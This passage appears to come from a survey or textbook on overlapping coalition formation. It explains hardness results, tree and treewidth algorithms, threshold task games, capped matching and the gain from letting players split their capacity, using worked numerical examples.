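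For example, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6} allow a total of 6 + 5 + 6 = 17, because the first and third together cover all six elements. If {2, 5, 6} replaces {4, 5, 6}, any two of the sets overlap, so only one consultant can have three clients and the best total is 16.

Zick and colleagues leave open the case where no player has more than two units. A small change to their construction shows that this case is NP-complete too. The change replaces each consultant with a consultant who has two days and an assistant who has one. Both can work with the clients in their set for 2 a day, or they can pool their three days on a joint project worth 5. Together they again earn 6 with three clients, 5 with the project and at most 4 otherwise, so the same argument applies. When players work in pairs, the problem is therefore easy if each player has one unit but already hard if some have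 two.

Both constructions need an option that uses several days at once. If every coalition took exactly one unit from each of two players, the problem would still be a form of matching, which a fast algorithm can solve for any capacities. The three-day project makes it worthwhile to serve either three clients or none, so three separate pairs act like one coalition of four. When each player can join only one coalition, the problem is NP-hard once coalitions of three are allowed, but when players can split their capacity, it can be NP-hard even if all the coalitions are pairs.

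### When contacts form a tree

Another way to restrict a game is to limit who can work with whom. In 1977, Roger Myerson proposed drawing the players as points and connecting two of them with a line if they are in contact. A coalition can form only if its members can all reach each other through lines between members. The contacts form a *tree* if exactly one route connects any two players, as in a company where everybody deals only with their boss and direct subordinates.

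Gabrielle Demange showed in *On group stability in hierarchies and networks* (2004) that when each player joins one coalition, a game on a tree always has an outcome in the core, whatever the coalitions are worth. Her proof gives a procedure for finding such an outcome, and Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Jennings (2012) restate it in *Coalitional Stability in Structured Environments*.

The algorithm can start with any player as the top of the tree. It first computes a guaranteed payoff for every player, working up from the outermost players, whose guaranteed payoff is what they earn alone. For any other player i, it considers each coalition that i can form with players below him and subtracts the other members' guaranteed payoffs from the coalition's value. The highest result is i's guaranteed payoff. The algorithm then works down the tree to form the coalitions. The top player forms the coalition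 that gave him his guaranteed payoff, and each member receives their own guaranteed payoff. The highest players still without a coalition do the same, until everyone has one.

Suppose a manager has three assistants who are in contact only with her. She earns 0 alone, and each assistant earns 2 alone.

| Assistants who join the manager | Value of the coalition | Left for the manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
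| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 8 | 4 |
| A and C | 6 | 2 |
| B and C | 6 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 9 | 3 |

The manager works with A and B, and C works alone. The manager receives 4 and the assistants receive 2 each. The total is 10, which is more than the 9 that all four could earn together.

No coalition can improve on this. The highest member of any coalition receives at least the coalition's value minus the guaranteed payoffs of the others, because his own guaranteed payoff is the largest such difference among the coalitions in which he is highest. The members together therefore receive at least what they could earn by leaving. The argument works only if every coalition has a highest member with the others below him, and a ring of contacts has no such order. The three-player game in which any two can earn 1 has such a ring, and its core is empty. Demange (2024) suggests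 in *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games* that this may be a reason organisations are arranged as trees.

A stable outcome always exists, but the procedure for finding it can be slow. A manager with 20 assistants, for example, has 2²⁰, or about a million, coalitions to compare. Chalkiadakis and colleagues show that the procedure is fast in two cases. If the contacts form a line, the i-th player has only i coalitions to consider, for a total of 210 with 20 players. If the game is superadditive, each player has only one coalition to consider, because the best one includes everyone below them. The grand coalition is then a best structure, and the procedure is used to find a stable way to divide its value.

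For other games on trees, even finding the best disjoint structure is NP-complete. To prove this, Chalkiadakis and colleagues give each assistant a number, which is also what that assistant earns alone. A coalition with the manager earns the sum of its assistants' numbers, plus 1 if that sum is exactly half the total for all the assistants. The players can gain the extra 1 only if some group of assistants has numbers that add up to exactly half the total, and deciding whether such a group exists is NP-complete. A core outcome always has the highest possible total earnings, so finding one on a tree is also NP-hard.

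That proof depends on large numbers, because the halving problem has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. The journal version of Zick and colleagues' paper removes this dependence. Suppose a building has n junctions connected by corridors, with one guard at each junction, and the guards are in contact only with a manager. A team of the manager and some guards earns n² if every corridor has a team member at one end or the other. Anyone alone earns 1, and other coalitions earn nothing. The best structure consists of the smallest team that watches every corridor, with each remaining guard alone. With four junctions in a row, the two middle guards are enough, and the total is 16 + 2 = 18. Finding the smallest such team in general is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard even though no coalition earns more than n².

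Each player in this game has one unit of resource, so finding the best structure is hard even without overlapping coalitions. A tree restricts which players can work together, but it doesn't limit how many coalitions the player at its center has to choose from.

### A second unit for one player

Overlap makes a difference on trees when the game is superadditive. Suppose the manager runs projects that each need several skills. One unit of her time, together with a group of assistants, earns 1 if the group has at least one person with each skill. Each assistant has one unit of time. If the manager also has one unit, no search is needed. Only one project can succeed and extra members do no harm, so the grand coalition earns the maximum of 1.

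With a second unit, the manager can run two projects and earn 2 if she can divide the assistants into two teams that each have every skill. Deciding whether such a division exists is the set splitting problem, which is NP-complete even if only three people have each skill. The division can be impossible even when at least two people have each skill. Suppose Paul and Quentin can cook, Quentin and Rosa can drive, and Rosa and Paul can keep accounts. Paul and Quentin must go to different teams, and so must Quentin and Rosa, which puts Paul and Rosa together and leaves Quentin's team without an accountant.

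When each player has one unit, the best structure is therefore obvious, and Demange's procedure quickly finds a stable division. If one player gets a second unit, finding the best structure becomes NP-hard, even though the contacts are the same.

In a 2014 preprint, Zick and colleagues tried to show that a second unit of the manager's time makes the problem hard, but their proof doesn't work. In their construction, a unit of the manager's time earns 1 with any group of assistants with no conflicts between them, and the proof relies on the highest total depending on the size of the largest such group. But a single assistant counts as such a group, so the manager can earn 2 by working with two assistants separately, whatever the conflicts are. In the journal version, they replaced this proof with the one about vertex cover.

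### Pairs on a tree

Finding the best structure is manageable when coalitions are small, the players' contacts form a tree, and capacities are small. Neither of the first two conditions is enough alone. Whether a game has this form is easy to check by drawing a line between any two players who can earn something as a pair and looking for a closed loop.

In the earlier example where the children can split their savings, Charlie and Marcie have $5 each, Pattie has $6, and tubs cost $7, $9 and $11. Suppose Charlie and Pattie aren't on speaking terms, so each can pool money only with Marcie. The only decision is how Marcie divides her money.

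| Marcie's dollars for Pattie | Tub with Pattie | Marcie's dollars for Charlie | Tub with Charlie | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 750 | 750 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 | 750 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 500 | 3 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 750 | 2 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 750 | 1 | 0 | 750 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The best total is 1,250 grams, the same amount the children could get if all three were friends. Once Marcie has decided how much to spend with Pattie, what she does with Charlie no longer affects Pattie.

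If Pattie had other friends further out, one would first work out how much ice cream she and they could get for each amount from $0 to $6 that she might keep for that side of the tree. Marcie would need only those seven numbers, however many people they summarised. Zick and colleagues' algorithm does this for any tree, from the outermost players to the top. Let uᵢ(z) be the most that player i and the players below can earn if i has z units to spend among them. At first this is just what i can earn alone with z units. The algorithm then adds the players directly below i one at a time. For player j, the new value of uᵢ(z) is

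max{v\*ᵢⱼ(x, y) + uᵢ(z − x) + uⱼ(Wⱼ − y)},

where x runs from 0 to z and y from 0 to Wⱼ. The first term is the most that i and j can earn from x units of i's capacity and y units of j's, which comes from the formula for leftover capacity. The second uses the old value of uᵢ, for what i does with the rest. The third is what j earns with the players further down.

The 2012 paper bounds the running time at about n · W⁶. Computing the table for each pair once and storing it reduces this to n · W⁴. For 100 people with 40 hours each, the 99 tables take about 73 million comparisons and combining them takes another 3.5 million, while the general formula would need 861¹⁰⁰.

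The limit to pairs matters here, because even coalitions of four can make the problem hard on a tree. Suppose a manager has ℓ units of time and each of her 3ℓ assistants has one. Certain groups of three assistants earn 1 when the manager and each member of the group contribute one unit. The players can earn ℓ in total exactly when some of these groups together include every assistant exactly once. Deciding whether they can is exact cover by 3-sets again, even though the contacts form a star with the manager at the center.

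### Contacts that are almost a tree

Many networks have a few loops. If four players sit in a ring and each deals only with their two neighbours, no single player separates the others, but players 1 and 3 together separate player 2 from player 4. Once players 1 and 3 have decided how much capacity to use with player 2 and how much with player 4, what players 2 and 4 do can't affect each other.

*Treewidth* measures how large such separating groups have to be. It is defined by covering the network with overlapping sets of players, called bags, and arranging the bags in a tree. Every player must be in some bag, and the two players at the ends of each line must share a bag. The bags that contain a given player must also form a connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the network is the smallest width possible. Subtracting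 one gives trees a treewidth of 1. The ring of four has the bags {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, and its treewidth is 2. Series-parallel networks, which are built by joining pieces end to end or side by side, have a treewidth of at most 2. Meir, Zick and colleagues mention them in *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks*.

The algorithm for pairs now goes from the outermost bags to a top bag. For each bag, it records the best total for every way the players shared with the next bag might divide their capacity. Zick and colleagues show that the running time is polynomial in n and (W + 1)ᵏ, where k is the treewidth. For small k, one can also find a suitable arrangement of bags quickly. They extend the method to compute what a group could gain by deviating.

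Most of the computation can go into finding the best structure inside a bag of k + 1 players. With the general formula, the number of comparisons for each bag is as follows.

| Treewidth | 3 units each | 10 units each | 40 units each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 4,356 | 741,321 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 287,496 | 638 million |
| 3 | 10,000 | 19 million | 550 billion |
| 5 | 1 million | 83 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

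Adding players only adds more bags to the tree decomposition, so the amount of computation grows slowly with the size of the network. It grows very fast with treewidth, and even faster if capacities are large.

Zick and colleagues also cover coalitions of more than two players by requiring every coalition to fit inside some bag. In the star with coalitions of four, this means that any two assistants who can be in the same coalition must share a bag, so the bags become very large when many coalitions are possible.

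If coalitions can have any size, low treewidth by itself doesn't help, even when each player joins just one coalition, as Meir and colleagues note. The example of the guards in the corridors shows that this can happen on a tree. Treewidth is more useful when the values come from the network. For instance, *Core stability recognition for minimum-cost spanning tree games* (2026) uses bags to check whether a division of the cost of connecting everyone to a network is stable.

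### How realistic the limits are

The fast algorithms need small capacities, small coalitions and a network that is close to a tree. Zick and colleagues defend the restriction to whole units by pointing out that people usually divide hours, money or computer memory into chunks. This seems right, but the number of chunks also has to be small. It is 40 for a working week counted in hours, but may be in the millions for a company's budget counted in dollars.

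Rounding to larger chunks is safe only if values change gradually. If the children counted their savings in $2 chunks and rounded down, Charlie's $5 and Marcie's $2 would count as $6, and they could no longer buy the $7 tub. With threshold tasks, a small rounding error can lose the task's whole value.

As examples of small coalitions, Zick and colleagues give market transactions, which usually involve only a few parties, and small teams that carry out large projects because big teams tend to be less efficient. Pairs describe buyers and sellers, or tutors and pupils, well. They fit a building site badly if the job needs a builder, an electrician and a plumber at the same time. Bags can still be used for such coalitions, but each coalition needs a bag with at least three players.

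The limit on contacts is probably the hardest to meet. Demange argues in *On group stability in hierarchies and networks* that hierarchies are widespread because they prevent instability by letting only some subgroups block an agreement. But people also work with colleagues in other branches, which a chart of who reports to whom doesn't show. If any two of 15 people in an office might pair up, some bag must include all 15. Even with three units each, the general formula then needs 10¹⁵ comparisons for that bag.

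A network can have high treewidth even when no player has many contacts. If 100 towns lie in a ten-by-ten grid and each works only with its immediate neighbours, no town has more than four partners, but the treewidth is 10. *Optimal Coalition Structures in Cooperative Graph Games* (2011) considers games in which each link has a positive or negative weight and a coalition earns the sum of the weights between its members. In these games, finding the best disjoint structure is NP-hard even on networks that can be drawn without crossing lines.

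## Cases in which sharing players makes the search easier

Unlike in the games of the previous section, a coalition's value in a threshold task game depends only on the total capacity its members contribute, not on who they are. This can make the best coalition structure much easier to find when players can split their capacity among coalitions than when they can't.

### Making up exact teams

Suppose a task takes 90 hours and is worth 1. Six players have 26, 29, 30, 31, 31 and 33 hours, or 180 in total, so they can complete at most two tasks. If each player can work on only one task, completing two requires two teams with exactly 90 hours each. No two players have 90 hours between them, so each team needs three members, and there are ten ways to divide six players into two such teams. Only two of the ten work. In both, one team has players with 26, 31 and 33 hours and the other has players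 with 29, 30 and 31, and the only difference is which 31-hour player is on which team. The obvious shortcut of giving the first task to the three players with the most hours fails, because they have 95 hours and leave only 85 for the second.

Now suppose the players have 27, 27, 27, 33, 33 and 33 hours. The total is again 180, but any three of them have 81, 87, 93 or 99 hours. One of the two teams always falls short, so disjoint teams complete only one task. If a single player divides his time, the players complete both:

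| Player's hours | 27 | 27 | 27 | 33 | 33 | 33 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First task | 27 | 27 | 0 | 33 | 3 | 0 | 90 |
| Second task | 0 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 30 | 33 | 90 |

There are ten ways to divide six players into teams of three, few enough to try them all. The number rises to 280 for nine players, 15,400 for twelve and about 1.2 billion billion for thirty. Chalkiadakis and colleagues prove that finding the best disjoint structure is NP-hard even with a single type of task. They reduce from the 3-Partition problem, which asks whether 3ℓ numbers that add up to ℓB, each between B/4 and B/2, can be divided into ℓ groups that each add up to B.

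Each number in the 3-Partition instance becomes the capacity of one player, and the task has threshold B and value 1. Completing ℓ tasks takes all ℓB hours the players have, so every team must have exactly B. Two players always have less than B and four always have more, so every team must have three members. The players can therefore earn ℓ exactly when the numbers can be divided into groups of three that each sum to B. 3-Partition is strongly NP-hard, so the disjoint problem stays hard even when all the capacities are small.

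Any four players have enough hours to complete a task, so thirty players can complete seven tasks by forming any seven teams of four. Finding out whether they can complete ten is hard.

### Adding up the hours

If the players can split their time between tasks, one division gives the number of tasks they can complete. Thirty players with 900 hours in total can complete 900/90 = 10 tasks of 90 hours each, whatever their individual capacities are.

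To assign players to tasks, one can line up their hours end to end and cut the line every 90 hours. In the second group of six, the first task takes all the hours of the three players with 27 hours each, plus 9 hours from the next player. The second task takes that player's other 24 hours and the last two players' combined 66 hours. With k tasks, there are at most k − 1 cuts between tasks, so at most k − 1 players have to join more than one coalition, and the best structure may need very little overlap.

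With several types of task, the players still only need to know their total capacity. By cutting up the line as before, they can complete any collection of tasks whose thresholds add up to no more than that total. No structure can complete a collection whose thresholds add up to more, because every completed task uses at least its threshold. This is the unbounded knapsack problem from the ice cream example, with total capacity as the budget. For thirty players with 40 hours each, solving it takes a table of 1,200 entries, whereas the general formula for leftover capacity would require about 861³⁰ comparisons.

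The table is necessary because choosing the task with the best return first can miss the best combination. With $16, the best purchase is the two smaller tubs, even though the largest tub offers the most ice cream per dollar.

The knapsack problem is still NP-hard when the numbers are very large, but Chalkiadakis and colleagues note that it is easy with at most two types of task. Hendrik Lenstra's 1983 algorithm for optimisation problems with a fixed number of whole-number variables extends this result to any fixed number of types.

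Letting players split their time can also make the search harder in some threshold task games. A single player who can do only one task picks the most valuable one within his capacity, but if he can divide his time among tasks, he has to solve a knapsack problem. With n players, the dynamic program for disjoint structures takes about 3ⁿ steps, even if their capacities have hundreds of digits. Disjoint membership is therefore easier to handle when there are few players and the numbers are enormous. Overlapping membership is easier with many players and moderate numbers, which is usually the situation when capacities are working hours.

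Habib, Polukarov and Gerding, in *Optimising Social Welfare in Multi-Resource Threshold Task Games*, apply the same idea to tasks that need several resources and are available in limited numbers. Suppose there are three tasks of one type, each needing 2 sensors and 3 units of computer memory and worth 2, and two tasks of another type, each needing 4 sensors and 1 unit of memory and worth 3. If the players together own 10 sensors and 8 units of memory, they do best by completing one task of the first type and two of the second, for a total value of 8. The number of players who own these resources does not affect this total.

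The underlying knapsack problem is strongly NP-hard if the number of resources can grow without limit, although Habib and colleagues describe it as strongly NP-hard whenever there is more than one. For two resources, a table with an entry for every combination of sensors and memory solves it in pseudo-polynomial time, and in this example the table has only 11 · 9 = 99 entries. Each further resource multiplies the size of the table, so it soon becomes impractical. Habib and colleagues instead use search methods that discard unpromising combinations early. In their tests, the method that sorted the available tasks into classes and chose one combination from each class did better on the difficult cases.

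### Why divisible players help

The one-coalition rule makes each player indivisible, so forming teams is like loading boxes into lorries, where a box that almost fits has to be left behind. If players can divide their time freely, it is more like loading sand, which can fill whatever space is left.

In some games, sharing players turns a hard problem into a *linear program*. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables, which may be fractions, while keeping other weighted sums of them within fixed limits. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a fast algorithm exists for linear programs.

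Suppose the input lists some coalitions and their values, and all the others are worth 0. Let x(S) be the fraction of capacity that each member of coalition S devotes to it, and suppose S then earns x(S) · v(S). The players want to maximise

the sum of x(S) · v(S) over all the listed coalitions,

and for each player, the x(S) of the coalitions that include him may add up to at most 1. If every x(S) has to be 0 or 1, this is the disjoint problem, which Sandholm and colleagues showed to be NP-hard by comparing it with set packing. If fractions are possible, it is a linear program with one variable for each coalition on the list.

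In the three-player game in which any two players earn 1, a disjoint structure can contain only one pair, so it earns 1. If each player splits their capacity equally between their two possible pairs, x(S) is ½ for each pair and the total is 1.5. The players can't do better, because earning 1 takes at least two players' worth of capacity and they have three. The linear bottleneck games of Zick and colleagues, in which a coalition's earnings are proportional to its smallest contribution, also lead to linear programs.

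This calculation assumes that partners don't have to work at the same time. That is true when they contribute money or write separate chapters of a book. But if partners have to be in the same room, the groups working at any moment are disjoint. The day's total is then an average of what disjoint structures earn, so it can't be more than the best of them earns. With three players, only one pair can meet at a time, so three half-day meetings would take a day and a half.

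Threshold tasks don't fit the linear program either, because a half-completed task earns nothing. Sharing makes the players divisible but not the tasks, so a knapsack problem remains. In the hard games of the previous section, even the players were not very divisible. Each had at most two or three whole days, so dividing up those days was still like a packing problem.

### Limiting the number of memberships

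Suppose again that membership is all-or-nothing, but that players can join as many coalitions as they like and joining one takes nothing away from another. The best structure then consists of every coalition with a positive value. In the four-player game used for the dynamic program, all 15 coalitions would form and earn 112, compared with 16 for the best disjoint structure. Each coalition can be decided on separately, so there is no need to search the 32,297 families of coalitions that cover four players.

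This also depends on coalitions not affecting each other's values. Suppose some coalitions would compete for the same customers, so that two competitors can't both form. Choosing the best coalitions then includes the independent set problem, which is NP-hard. That problem is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two joined by a line.

Few people have time for every worthwhile coalition, so a cap on the number of memberships is more realistic. For pairs, caps cause no serious difficulty. A *b-matching* is a set of pairs in which each player i belongs to at most bᵢ pairs, and there are fast methods for finding both the largest b-matching and the most valuable one (Dudycz and Paluch, 2017, *Optimal General Matchings*). If only pairs count in the four-player game, the results are as follows.

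| Most pairs per player | Best total | Pairs that form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| 2 | 30 | all except {1, 4} and {2, 3} |
| 3 | 42 | all six |

One way to find these totals is to turn the problem into ordinary matching, where each point can have only one partner. Each player gets as many slots as the cap allows. Each possible pair gets two markers, one for each member. A marker can be matched with either the pair's other marker or a slot of its player, and either match is worth what the pair would earn.

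The pair {1, 2}, for example, earns 9. If it doesn't form, its two markers are matched to each other and add 9 to the matching's value. If it forms, each marker is matched to a slot, and together they add 18. If only one marker is matched to a slot, it adds 9, the same as when the pair doesn't form. The value of the best matching is therefore the sum of all the pairs' values plus the best total under the cap. With a cap of two, that is 42 + 30 = 72. The matching problem has only 8 slots and 12 markers, and it stays small for larger games because no player can use more than n − 1 slots.

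For coalitions of three, the problem is hard even with a cap of one, because it then includes exact cover by 3-sets. Raising the cap doesn't make it easier in general. With a cap of two, one can add a high-value coalition for each player, shared with two new players who have no other coalitions to join. Every original player joins this coalition and has one membership left, so the original problem remains. The problem becomes easy again only when the cap is high enough for players to join every coalition they want.

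### When pairs are easy and when they are hard

Matching with caps is easy, but the previous section showed that the problem can be NP-hard for pairs whose value depends on how much each member contributes. This is because a cap limits how many coalitions a player can join, while a single coalition in the capacity model can use several units of a player's capacity.

Suppose a consultant has two days. She can spend each day with a client, or use both for a project of her own. If each day is treated as a player, her project is a pair of players, so the problem is still a matching problem. The three-day projects that made the problem hard would have to be groups of three. The problem is easy when no coalition uses more than two units in total, but it can be hard when some use three, even if no coalition has more than two members.

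A consultant who could do a three-day project instead of serving clients should have either three clients or none. If she just has a cap of three clients, she can take any number from 0 to 3, and each one adds to her earnings.

Mathematicians have studied a general version in which each player has a list of acceptable numbers of partners. In 1988 Gérard Cornuéjols gave a fast algorithm for deciding whether an acceptable set of pairs exists if no list skips more than one number in a row. For example, a list may allow zero or two partners but not one. Dudycz and Paluch extended the result to finding the largest acceptable set. *Optimal General Factor Problem and Jump System Intersection* (2022) credits them with a fast method for finding the most valuable acceptable set too, and derives the same result in a different way.

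Someone who will work either no shifts or three skips two numbers in a row, 1 and 2. *Density Matters* (2026) points out that such gaps make the problem NP-hard. The proof is a simple reduction from exact cover, in which every set needs 0 or 3 partners and every element needs exactly 1. The consultants' earnings create the same requirements. Low treewidth helps here too. *Density Matters* cites an algorithm for arbitrary lists that runs in time about (M + 1)³ᵏ, where M is the largest acceptable number and k is the treewidth of the network.

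### Covering everyone at least once

Another way to relax the one-coalition rule is to require only that every player belongs to at least one coalition. Shehory and Kraus (1996), in *Formation of overlapping coalitions for precedence-ordered task-execution among autonomous agents*, argue that limiting each player to one coalition can waste resources and skills. Their agents work towards a common goal, and some tasks can begin only after others are finished. Shehory and Kraus (1998), in *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, give algorithms for both disjoint coalitions, which they treat as *set partitioning*, and overlapping coalitions, which they treat as *set covering*.

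Set partitioning and set covering both start with a list of possible coalitions and their costs, and the goal is to find the cheapest selection that includes every player. Each player must appear exactly once in set partitioning, but may appear more than once in set covering. If the list contains only {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, selecting both solves the covering problem, but the partitioning problem has no solution because player 3 would appear twice.

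For longer lists, even deciding whether a partition exists is NP-complete, because exact cover by 3-sets is a special case. Deciding whether a cover exists only requires checking that every player appears somewhere on the list.

Finding the cheapest cover is still NP-hard, but a simple greedy method finds one whose cost is within a known factor of the lowest possible. It repeatedly chooses the coalition with the lowest cost per player not yet covered. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 cost 2, 3 and 6 alone, and the coalition of all three costs 7. The method first takes player 1 alone, because 2 is less than 7/3. It then takes player 2, because 3 is less than 7/2, and finally player 3, because 6 is less than 7. The total is 11, although the coalition of all three costs only 7.

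Vašek Chvátal proved in 1979 that if no coalition has more than k members, the greedy method's cover costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times as much as the cheapest cover. If the cost of each chosen coalition is split equally among the players it newly covers, these shares add up to the greedy method's total cost. Suppose a coalition in the cheapest cover has cost c. While j of its members are still uncovered, the greedy method could choose it at a cost of c/j per uncovered member, so the next member covered has a share of at most c/j. The members' shares therefore total at most c · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), and summing over the coalitions in the cheapest cover gives the bound. The factor is about 1.83 for coalitions of up to three members and 2.93 for coalitions of up to ten.

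Shehory and Kraus report "low ratio bounds" for their algorithms, meaning that the results stay within a limited factor of the best possible ones. The agents share the computation and can stop at any time with a usable result. Shehory and Kraus also tested the methods in simulations and in a working agent system. Chalkiadakis and colleagues point out that the work on overlapping coalitions doesn't address whether the coalitions are stable. Stability matters less when all the agents serve the same goal.

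Covering has no advantage over partitioning if removing a member never raises a coalition's cost. In the five-player example, dropping player 3 from {3, 4, 5} gives the partition {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, which costs no more than the cover. Covering helps when both coalitions need player 3, for instance because nobody else can do that player's work.

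## What players gain by joining several coalitions

Three players have 2 hours each. A task takes 3 hours and pays 1, and there are as many tasks as the players want. If each player can join only one coalition, two of them can complete a task together, but the third doesn't have enough time to complete another. If player 2 splits their time, the players can complete two tasks:

| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
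| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours on the first task | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Hours on the second task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Letting players join several coalitions doubles the total value from 1 to 2. The players can then divide that value so that no pair would earn more by leaving to work on its own, whereas no such division exists when coalitions must be disjoint.

The *gain ratio* is the highest total the players can reach with overlapping structures, divided by the highest they can reach with disjoint ones. It is 2 in this example and 1.25 for the children with $5, $5 and $6, who can buy 1,250 grams of ice cream if they split their savings and 1,000 grams if they don't. The ratio is never below 1, because the players can always choose not to split anything.

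### No general upper limit

Suppose a single player has 40 hours, and each task takes 1 hour and pays 1. If the player can join only one coalition, and a coalition does only one task, the player earns 1. If the player can form 40 one-member coalitions, the player earns 40. With k hours, the player earns k times as much by forming k coalitions as by joining one, so the ratio has no upper limit.

Nobody works with anybody else in this example. The gain comes entirely from the rule that a coalition does only one task. If a coalition could use its hours for several tasks, the ratio would be 1. A very high ratio may therefore be a poor measure of the value of sharing people between teams. Studying games in which nobody can complete a task alone helps to measure that value.

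### At most double when nobody can do a task alone

If there is one type of task, with threshold T and value 1, and every player has a capacity below T, the gain ratio is at most 2.

The reason is that we can form disjoint groups one at a time, adding players to each until it has at least T, and stop when the remaining players have less than T between them. Each group had less than T before its last member joined, and that member brought less than T, so each group has less than 2T. If this produces m groups, all the players together have less than 2mT + T = (2m + 1)T. Every task in an overlapping structure uses at least T, so the players can complete at most 2m tasks by splitting their time, compared with the m they can complete without splitting it.

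The three-player example reaches this limit, and so do some larger games. Five players with 4 hours each can complete two 5-hour tasks in disjoint teams, but four if they split their time, since they have 20 hours in total. More generally, the ratio is exactly 2 when an odd number of players, at least three, each have T − 1 hours for T-hour tasks and T is at least the number of players.

The gain is usually smaller. The following table shows how many 3-hour tasks players can complete when each has 2 hours.

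| Players | Disjoint coalitions | Overlapping coalitions | Gain ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |

When coalitions are disjoint, each task needs two players, who waste one of their four combined hours. If players can split their time between coalitions, they can use that hour on another task, so the ratio of tasks completed with overlapping coalitions to tasks completed with disjoint ones approaches 4/3 as the number of players grows.

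The gain shrinks further when each player's resources are small compared with the task. If nobody has more than a tenth of T, each group in the proof has less than 1.1T, so the ratio is below 1.1 + 1/m. With 20 groups, it is below 1.15. A charity with hundreds of volunteers who each give a few hours therefore gains little by letting them split their time between large projects, while a firm with three specialists may gain much more.

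The limit of 2 also holds for any number of task types, if no player can complete any of the tasks alone. As in the previous section, we can line up the players' hours in the best overlapping structure end to end and cut the line into tasks. A player who worked on both the first and the third task would have to do the whole second task alone, which is impossible. So no player works on two odd-numbered tasks or on two even-numbered tasks. Disjoint teams can therefore complete either all the odd-numbered tasks or all the even-numbered ones, and one of these two sets is worth at least half the total.

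If some players can complete tasks alone, the limit depends on how large they are. Suppose again that there is one type of task, with threshold T, and that no player has more than qT, for some whole number q of at least 2. The ratio is then at most q. To prove this, let every player with at least T work alone and group the others as before. A player working alone could have completed at most q tasks, and a group could have completed about two.

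The grouping method is also useful in practice, because finding the best disjoint structure in these games is NP-hard. The method is fast, and with one type of task and no player above the threshold, the structure it produces earns at least half as much as the best overlapping structure, and therefore at least half as much as the best disjoint one.

### When overlap adds nothing

In a threshold task game with one type of task, players gain nothing by joining several coalitions if disjoint teams leave too little capacity unused to complete another task. This happens when the players have less than 2T in total, where T is the capacity a task requires, because they can then complete at most one task even with overlapping coalitions. It also happens when every player has 30 hours and a task takes 90, because three players have exactly the hours a task needs.

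With unequal capacities, it can be hard to tell whether players gain anything by splitting their time. The thirty players from the previous section have 900 hours in total. They can complete ten 90-hour tasks if they split their time and at least seven if they don't, so the ratio is at most 10/7, or about 1.43. Deciding whether it is exactly 1 means solving the 3-Partition problem.

Splitting time among coalitions can raise the total even without thresholds. In the linear program of the previous section, for example, a coalition earns in proportion to the share of capacity that its members devote to it. But splitting time adds nothing to the total if every coalition is a pair with one member from each of two separate groups, such as tutors and pupils.

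To see why, suppose some players split their time and these partial pairs form a loop. Each pair crosses from one group to the other, so the loop has an even number of pairs. Alternately raising and lowering the time each pair spends together by the same small amount therefore leaves every player's total time unchanged. Either this change or its opposite doesn't reduce earnings, so that change can continue until some pair spends no time together. A similar adjustment works if the partial pairs form a chain. Repeating these adjustments eventually leaves only disjoint pairs.

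The argument fails for loops with an odd number of pairs. In the three-player game where any two players can earn 1, the three pairs form such a loop, and the ratio is 1.5, the highest possible for pairs with proportional earnings.

Larger coalitions allow larger gains. Suppose seven players can form the following seven groups of three, each of which earns 1 if its members work in it full time:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

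Any two groups share a member, so a disjoint structure can contain only one of them and earns 1. Each player belongs to three groups. If each player gives a third of their time to each of these, the seven groups together earn 7/3, or about 2.33. Zoltán Füredi, Jeff Kahn and Paul Seymour proved in 1993 that for coalitions of up to k members, the ratio in such games is at most k − 1 + 1/k, which is 1.5 for pairs and 7/3 for groups of three.

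### What a second membership may cost

So far, players have been able to split their time without reducing what they earn. In practice, someone on two teams has to attend two sets of meetings and keep track of two projects. In the three-player example, suppose that every membership after a player's first reduces total earnings by s. Only player 2 has a second membership, so the overlapping structure earns 2 − s and the disjoint one earns 1. The two structures therefore earn the same when s is 1, the full value of a task.

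If first memberships also cost c each, the pair earns 1 − 2c, while the overlapping structure, with four memberships, earns 2 − 4c. This is twice as much, so overlap is better whenever the pair is worth forming, that is, when c is below ½.

In larger games, a small amount of overlap can be best when the cost is moderate. An example is the game with five players who have 4 hours each and a 5-hour task, where each extra membership again costs s.

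| Tasks completed | Extra memberships | Total after costs | Best when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | s is above 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 − s | s is between ½ and 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 − 3s | s is below ½ |

The third task requires only one player to split their time. The fourth requires two more players to split theirs and uses up all the remaining slack. A manager who compared only disjoint teams and the four-task arrangement would switch back to disjoint teams at s = ⅔, even though three tasks with one shared player would earn more than either.

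Lost time can be much more damaging than a cost in money. The three players have exactly 6 hours between them, and two tasks take exactly 6. If player 2 loses even a minute switching between tasks, the players can't complete the second one. If each player had 2 hours and 15 minutes instead, player 2 would need to give each task only 45 minutes and could lose up to 45 minutes switching. Divided attention has the same effect if an hour split between tasks gets less done than an hour spent on one.

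Congestion can also reduce the gain from overlap. If the two completed tasks compete for the same customers, each may earn less than 1. Overlap is then worthwhile only if each earns more than ½.

### Simulations with a disjoint baseline

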